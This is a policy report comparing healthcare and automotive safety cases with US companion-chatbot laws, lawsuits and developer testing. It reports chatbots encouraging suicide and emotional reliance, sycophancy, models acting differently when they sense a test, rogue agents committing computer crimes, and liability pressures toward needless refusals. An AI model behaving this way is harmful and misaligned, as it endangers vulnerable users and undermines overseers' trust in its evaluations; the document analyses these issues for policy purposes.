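The two sectors differ because a hospital employs the people who use the product, so it can train them, give them time to check notes and audit the results. Carmakers cannot ask millions of private drivers to write local risk assessments, so they have to include drivers' predictable behaviour in their own analysis. This is why ISO 21448 covers misuse and why the automotive scheme has no real counterpart to DCB0160. Car companies do divide safety work among themselves, through agreements that state which tasks a supplier performs.

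Neither the healthcare scheme nor the automotive one separates user safety from technical safety exactly. ISO 26262 covers only the malfunctions that could injure someone, ISO/SAE 21434 covers theft as well as injury, and the DCB standards protect patients, who mostly aren't users. In both sectors, a good result in one file can't replace a missing result in another. The EU's test for a safety component is less complete because it has no counterpart to ISO 21448.

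### How often the files exist

The NHS scheme has a serious weakness because most of the files seem to be missing. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations how many digital technologies they had in use and how many had each safety case. Replies came from 204 organisations, and 178 gave totals, which added up to 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

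Of the deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases, 13.3% had one, and 70.1% had neither. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because organisations answered different questions. Thirteen organisations reported that everything they used was fully assured. The average organisation had both safety cases for 34.7% of its technologies, about twice the share across all deployments, so organisations with more products must generally have had both for a smaller share of them.

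Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The organisations reported anything from no technologies to 1,115, and three hospital trusts said they used only three each, which suggests that they disagreed about what to count. Where an organisation couldn't state its total, the researchers added up the products it had information about, which would make compliance look better than it was. On the other hand, a safety case that exists in a hospital but not in a central register would count as missing. Oskrochi also concludes that more than 10,000 technologies lack documented assurance. That number seems to come from applying the 70% to all 14,747 deployments, including thousands whose status nobody reported.

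In most cases the document is missing, so nobody can show that the hospital did its part. The manufacturer may have transferred a control to a hospital that never recorded it. A missing document doesn't prove that a product is dangerous, and the study didn't measure harm to patients.

A follow-up in August 2026 looked for the reasons. BMJ Group reports that hospital trusts had on average the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. The average trust in the first study had 107 technologies, or about 80 per full-time officer. An officer who spent 220 working days a year on nothing else would have less than three days for each product. The real figure is probably lower, because many officers have other duties. The researchers also found poor understanding of the standards. A few organisations refused the request under exemptions for preventing crime or for health and safety, which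 suggests that they had misunderstood what clinical safety is.

The researchers propose that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, should enforce the standards, and that a central body should do part of the assessment. Central assessment would help most where hospitals repeat the same work. If 100 hospitals use the same note-taking tool, one team could analyse the common hazards, leaving each hospital to assess those specific to its own record system, staff and patients. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises example hazard logs during 2026 and 2027. These could save time, but a clinic that copies one without checking its own practice would have very little assurance that the tool is safe there, even if its file is complete.

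Outsiders can't make a similar count for cars because manufacturers generally keep their safety cases confidential. Investigations after crashes and recalls reveal parts of these safety cases, but outsiders see little of a company's successes.

### Hazards that fall between the files

MHRA's decision on note-taking tools has revived an old complaint that everyone may be concerned about a hazard without anyone being responsible for dealing with it. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) argues that a summariser selects what is important enough to include, which can influence a diagnosis even if its maker describes it as an administrative aid. The RCP expects responsibility for harmful omissions to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. It also objects that similar tools may face different rules because they are marketed differently, and MHRA's own example of two identical products confirms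 this.

The MHRA's position is reasonable where a clinician can check the output against what they know. Such checking works fairly well for an invented diagnosis but much less well for an omission, because the doctor sees a fluent, complete-looking note and has only memory to compare it with. Some information may be lost before the tool produces any text. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports experts' concern that compression removes sound the software classes as unnecessary, which no doctor could detect by reading the note. Doctors also object that they have no training in judging the accuracy of such products.

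The practical loss may be smaller than the college implies. Until the new guidance, suppliers needed registration in the lowest class of medical device to join the NHS's supplier registry, as NHS's *Latest news* announced in October 2025. Manufacturers in that class generally declare their own compliance, and only products in higher classes need certification by an outside body. But manufacturers in the lowest class still have a legal duty to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. For a tool that isn't a device, those tasks depend on the DCB standards, contracts and the hospital's own incident reports. Suppliers also self-certify for the registry, and NHS England only does preliminary checks that they have completed the requirements.

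Gaps also arise between organisations. Suppose a hospital's tool omits the allergy, another program turns the note into a discharge letter, and a GP's system extracts a list of conditions from that letter. Each organisation could assess its own product competently and still assume that the previous one had passed on the allergy. When NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025, all of them identified gaps, including in the coverage of interactions between complex systems, collaboration across organisations and the governance of AI. The groups still wanted the standards to stay mandatory and knew of no other standard that could replace them.

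Carmakers have a similar problem within a single company. If mud covers part of a stop sign and the car drives past it, the team working on ISO 21448 should have considered that. If a prankster covers the same part with a sticker, that team may leave the case to the security team because the interference is deliberate, while the security team may leave it out because the attack is on the surroundings and not on the car's electronics. The AI team may have tested damaged signs, but only the kinds in its data. The person approaching the junction faces the same danger whether mud or a sticker covers the sign. A company can reduce the risk of such gaps by recording "the car fails to stop at a stop sign" as one hazard with one owner, and having each team list under it the causes it has tested and those it expects another team to cover.

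## Safety requirements for chatbots and companion apps

Until 2025, companies that made companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, faced almost no safety standards comparable to those for cars and healthcare. US state legislatures have since written most of the requirements, often at the urging of parents whose children died.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and in April 2025 he died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the *First Amended Complaint* filed by their lawyers, Edelson PC, ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

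The parents allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They claim that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation and help users feel heard. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. If these claims are true, much of the danger came from OpenAI's specification. But the parents also quote an instruction not to "encourage or enable self-harm", so by their own account some of the replies broke OpenAI's rules.

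OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that the company's filing also lists "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. If the complaint quotes OpenAI's instructions correctly, "unforeseeable use" is hard to accept, because OpenAI had foreseen conversations about suicide and written rules for them. The referrals are evidence that one safeguard kept operating but wasn't enough.

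Under American product liability law, a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its maker's design, and a *design defect* if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. The parents claim a design defect and a failure to warn, but no manufacturing defect, so they don't have to prove that ChatGPT malfunctioned. OpenAI has acknowledged, however, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

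### California's two chatbot laws

California passed its first companion chatbot law six months after Raine's death. The law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, game characters that can't discuss sensitive subjects, and simple voice assistants.

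Under SB 243, the operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

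From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This figure will be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that more users are in distress, that the system detects distress better, or that it has started issuing referrals in response to jokes. The report doesn't have to include how many users in crisis the system missed, or what users did after seeing a referral.

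The second law goes much further for children, which it defines as everyone under 18. Its authors called it Adam's Law after Raine, according to a California Senate press release. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must do the following, among other things:

- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess its risks to children, summarise any test results for each "covered harm", and reasonably mitigate the risks it finds.
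- If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct route to a helpline.
- Switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- Take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging disordered eating, claiming to be human or conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance, and excessive flattery.
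- Test with representative children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features, first by January 2028 and then every two years.

An operator can determine users' ages through signals that other state laws require from devices and app stores, or it can give every user the protections meant for children. The second option would also cover children who use a parent's account, whom an age signal would miss.

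Covered harm includes foreseeable physical and financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe, foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". That standard could exclude the children most at risk. Kempermann and colleagues' experiment suggested that ordinary advice can be far more dangerous to a vulnerable person, and a child with severe anxiety may suffer from a conversation that wouldn't trouble most children. The law would still cover any foreseeable physical injury to that child.

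One provision directly addresses safeguards that weaken over time. An operator may give users aged 16 or 17 memory across conversations by default only if it has effective controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures, such as limits on long exchanges. This is a robustness requirement, which is unusual in a law about children's wellbeing. The time limits may also help by making very long sessions less common. But a stored conversation can still reach hundreds of messages despite an hour's limit, because users aged 16 or 17 can reopen it the next day.

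Memory can also protect users, as OpenAI's safety notes do, and the law exempts information that is necessary to ensure a child's safety.

Operators must arrange an independent audit by January 2029, every two years after that, and before releasing any modification that their own assessment finds riskier for children. The auditor checks whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and certifies the result under penalty of perjury. The auditor must also describe how the protective measures were tested for effectiveness, but doesn't have to determine whether fewer children came to harm. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit until 2032, which probably exempts most companies that make only companion apps.

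Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million, even if none was injured.

SB 1119 seems to leave a gap in the protections for minors. It removes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and sets no separate date for the removal. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the old duties would lapse six months before the new ones begin. The general rules on disclosure and suicide protocols would continue.

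### The common core of twelve state laws

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. All except New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors, usually against sexual content, emotional manipulation and techniques for keeping them engaged.

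These rules would have given Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76, less protection than they would give a teenager. In several states, the ban on chatbots claiming to be human applies only when the user is a minor. Washington's ban covers all users and fits his case most closely. A disclosure rule alone might not have protected him, and courts would have to decide whether Meta's notice, which scrolled off the screen, was "clear and conspicuous".

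The states differ more in how they treat a user who stays in crisis. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the AI should intervene when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Tobey and colleagues say the only other reference to clinical practice is Hawaii's requirement for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts, but SB 243 contains the same requirement. Oregon's rule better fits a case like the one the Raines describe, in which the user had already seen many referrals.

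Connecticut takes the strictest approach to minors. Most states require reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, but Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Read literally, this could exclude nearly every open-ended chatbot, because even a model that produces a forbidden reply once in a million conversations is capable of it, and determined testers can usually find such a reply. How many chatbots the law excludes will depend largely on whether courts take "reasonably foreseeable" to mean foreseeable in ordinary use or foreseeable under determined attack.

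### Duties on the model, the product and the outcome

The duties in these laws call for different kinds of evidence, depending on whether they concern what the model writes, what the product includes or what happens to people.

| Duty | Where it appears | What has to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't claim to be human | Washington, for all users; SB 1119, for children | The model's replies |
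| It doesn't encourage emotional reliance | SB 1119 | The model's replies |
| It refers users in crisis to help | All twelve states | A product feature that depends on the model noticing the crisis |
| Use stops after an hour | SB 1119 | A product feature |
| Children and parents can find the controls | SB 1119 | A product feature, tested with people |
| It poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors | An earlier draft of SB 1119 | The outcome for people |
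| Its use causes no injury | New Jersey's A5607, still a bill | The outcome for people |

Engineers don't necessarily have to retrain a model to meet the duties about its replies. An earlier version of SB 1119 listed model training and system instructions as examples of suitable measures, but the final version requires only "reasonable measures" (CalMatters, 2026), so engineers can apply a remedy in whichever part of the system it works best.

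The duty to refer users in crisis implicitly requires a chatbot to detect the crisis, but neither Californian law sets a maximum rate of missed cases. The hypothetical chatbot that missed 440 of 10,000 disclosures a week would have had a protocol and a published description of it. Its operator might therefore comply with SB 243 even though hundreds of people a week saw no referral.

The same earlier draft of SB 1119 also included a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. Lawmakers removed this duty, which was the closest the bill came to user safety as Guide 51 defines it. The remaining duty is to mitigate the risks that the operator's own assessment identifies, so an operator that overlooks a hazard may have no specific duty to deal with it.

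SB 53, a separate California law on catastrophic risk signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the models that require the most computation. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon, a crime the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

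A chatbot that contributed to a thousand separate suicides would not meet this definition, which requires a single incident. A model that helps a terrorist build a weapon may still be safe for its ordinary users. California therefore needs both laws, and a company's compliance with one is weak evidence that it complies with the other.

### Liability despite reasonable care

*New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that A5607, a bill before the New Jersey Assembly, would treat chatbots as consumer products and give providers a duty to ensure that their use "does not cause injury to a user". A provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose, customer-service and companion chatbots, and applies to businesses that develop or distribute them. A committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention,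 on 19 October 2026, and it then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee.

The two approaches give an injured child different things to prove:

**SB 1119: the operator broke a listed duty, AND the child suffered actual harm as a result.**

**A5607: use of the chatbot caused an injury.**

A 15-year-old might use a fully compliant companion app for two hours every day, gradually stop seeing friends, and become seriously depressed. His parents would have no claim under SB 1119, because the operator broke none of its duties. Under A5607, as Giella describes it, they would have a claim if they could prove that the app caused the depression.

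Under strict liability, the family doesn't need to obtain the company's specification or find out which safeguard failed. The company also has to pay for harm that results from its decisions about exposure, such as promoting a chatbot to lonely older people, even when a court might not consider those decisions careless.

Proving causation is the difficult part, and A5607 would not make it easier. OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case, that Adam had been at risk for years, would still be available under strict liability. Experts on each side would still have to argue about what would have happened without the chatbot.

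Strict liability could also encourage unhelpful refusals. A family can point to a harmful answer, but proving that someone died because a chatbot declined to talk is much harder. Providers would therefore have a reason to shut down conversations about self-harm, even though a supportive reply and a referral might serve the user better. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would reduce this pressure by giving companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm. Its penalty is higher, at $20,000 per violation compared with $5,000 under A5607.

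Lawyers in Britain are still debating whether a chatbot is a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. A toy with a built-in chatbot is clearly a product, but the same chatbot in a web browser may not be. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025, including how it should apply to software and AI.

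People who favour including chatbots in product law point out that the danger is the same whether software arrives in a box or over the internet. Opponents argue that a chatbot mostly supplies information, which product law has traditionally not covered. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. British courts don't have to follow that ruling, and a newspaper is a poor comparison for a companion chatbot, because a column gives every reader the same advice, while a chatbot adapts to one person over months in ways its maker decides.

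### ITIF's objections and the case for a duty of care

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, accepts that children need some protection from chatbots but objects to much of what the states require. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that lawmakers are copying failed social media rules, such as age verification and outright bans. It criticises vague definitions of harm and talk of "addiction", and warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of requirements. It also opposes mandatory time limits, content restrictions and bans on targeted advertising, and objects to what it calls scapegoating sycophancy.

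ITIF would rather give parents better controls. It proposes an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device. Websites and apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. ITIF also supports specific rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide, along with more research.

This differs less from California's SB 1119 than it sounds, because that law also relies on age signals, parental controls and crisis referrals. ITIF's objection to time limits has some force, because the law's text includes no evidence that use becomes harmful at two hours a day. A lonely child who spends 20 minutes with a manipulative chatbot may be in more danger than one who spends three hours on an interactive story.

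The sycophancy objection is weaker, because OpenAI itself considered flattery serious enough to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

Relying on parents to set the child flag fails when they don't know it exists, because every app then treats the child as an adult. California's protective settings are on by default and only a parent can loosen them, so they also protect children whose parents do nothing.

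*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to go beyond lists of features and give companies a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The group also wants companies to demonstrate that care through safety tests with published results. It argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that their interest in keeping users engaged works against safety. Meta, for instance, was training chatbots to message users first so that they would return. No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children.

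Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". In conversations about suicide, disordered eating and distorted perceptions of reality, the chatbot didn't reliably recommend a hotline or a professional. The group suggests that OpenAI would probably have caught this if the law had required risk assessments. But OpenAI had already described the weakness publicly in 2025. It had no outside obligation to fix the problem before release, and that is the better argument for a duty of care.

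A duty of care covers hazards that no specific rule lists, which matters when products change every few months. But a company may learn what counts as reasonable only when it loses in court. Compliance with detailed rules is easier to test, but the rules become outdated more easily. A good law could combine the two, with specific rules for known hazards, such as a chatbot missing a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and a general duty for the rest. SB 1119 had that structure until lawmakers deleted the general duty.

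### What developers test

Developers publish much of their own evidence in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has separate findings on harm to users, attacks on the model and catastrophic misuse. The table also includes figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from *Section 8*, an online summary of that model's card.

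| What the tests concern | How they work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User wellbeing | Simulated users discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of long exchanges about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 in 64%; Opus 5.5 was comparable to Opus 5 on mental health |
| Resistance to manipulation | Testers try jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported test of prompt injection; no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
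| Catastrophic misuse | Experts and tests probe for help with weapons, cyberattacks and the like | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with novel ones |

A good result in one area of safety is weak evidence about the others. Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection well, but when it worked as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. Neither result shows how it would respond to a depressed user.

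"Manipulation" can also mean that a model manipulates people. In September 2025, Google added this kind of manipulation to its framework for severe risks, covering models that could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its equivalent framework and left it to its usage policies. Both decisions concern large-scale harm, such as swaying an election, more than harm to a single user, such as a companion app persuading a lonely person not to see friends.

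*Section 8* attributes the rise from 64% to 94% to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for earlier concerns about how the model presented its own role. The comparison is fair if Anthropic scored both models with the new graders, but if each model had its own graders, part of the improvement may come from the scoring. As with OpenAI's tests, the failure rate is probably lower in ordinary use than in these tests.

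Tests of reliance and delusions are less prominent. One of Anthropic's cards has headings for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, but its mental health chapter has none for emotional reliance or delusions. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, and it reported good results for difficult long conversations. Common Sense Media later judged the version for teenagers much less favourably. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the charity examined the product that teenagers use.

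Anthropic ran its published wellbeing tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude has on its website, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. This makes sense for comparing models, but the scores don't measure the version of Claude that visitors to the website use.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. The update protected people who used that website. A company that built a companion app on the same model would have started with the weakness but not the fix, and might have added a persona that made matters worse. SB 1119 rightly makes whoever offers the chatbot to users responsible for assessing its risks, and submitting the model's card isn't enough.

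For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic also controls who gets the product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Restricting access works in these fields because Anthropic can verify a laboratory. Since it can't ask users to prove that they are not in despair, it has to make the general product safe for people whose condition it doesn't know.

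Models' awareness of being tested makes all these scores less certain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high on test awareness in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence what it did. Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed. The audit covered behaviour in general, but test awareness could also affect how a model responds to a simulated teenager in crisis.

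None of these published scores measures what happened to a user afterwards, such as whether they called the helpline, closed the app or told a parent. SB 1119 goes slightly further by requiring operators to test their safety features with real children and parents. It also requires a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the operator, and the state's attorney general must set up a complaints system by January 2028. Complaints can reveal harms that no benchmark includes, though they can't establish how common those harms are.

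### Consumer protection and technical incidents

US regulators have begun to treat technical incidents as a consumer protection matter. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children, a user safety question. Its 2026 inquiries are broader. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

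Eight state attorneys general also connected user safety with technical safety when they sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Most of the examples involve harm to users, such as encouraging suicide and delusions or giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. But the states also cite "rogue" agents that committed computer crimes or acted against the user's intentions, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

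The victims of a rogue agent are often the owners of the systems it breaks into, not the customers a consumer agency exists to protect. Deception law can still cover such incidents, because the test is whether a company's claims match the facts. If a company advertises its product as "trustworthy and reliable", as the states say OpenAI did, a serious malfunction is evidence against that claim whether or not it injured a customer. A company that promised less would be harder to sue on this ground.

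The FTC can also act against *unfair* practices, even when a company has made no false promise. It must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is close to the engineers' idea of an intolerable risk, and it could apply to a chatbot that works as its maker intended. The FTC would have more trouble identifying an injured consumer if a rogue agent damaged only a stranger's website.
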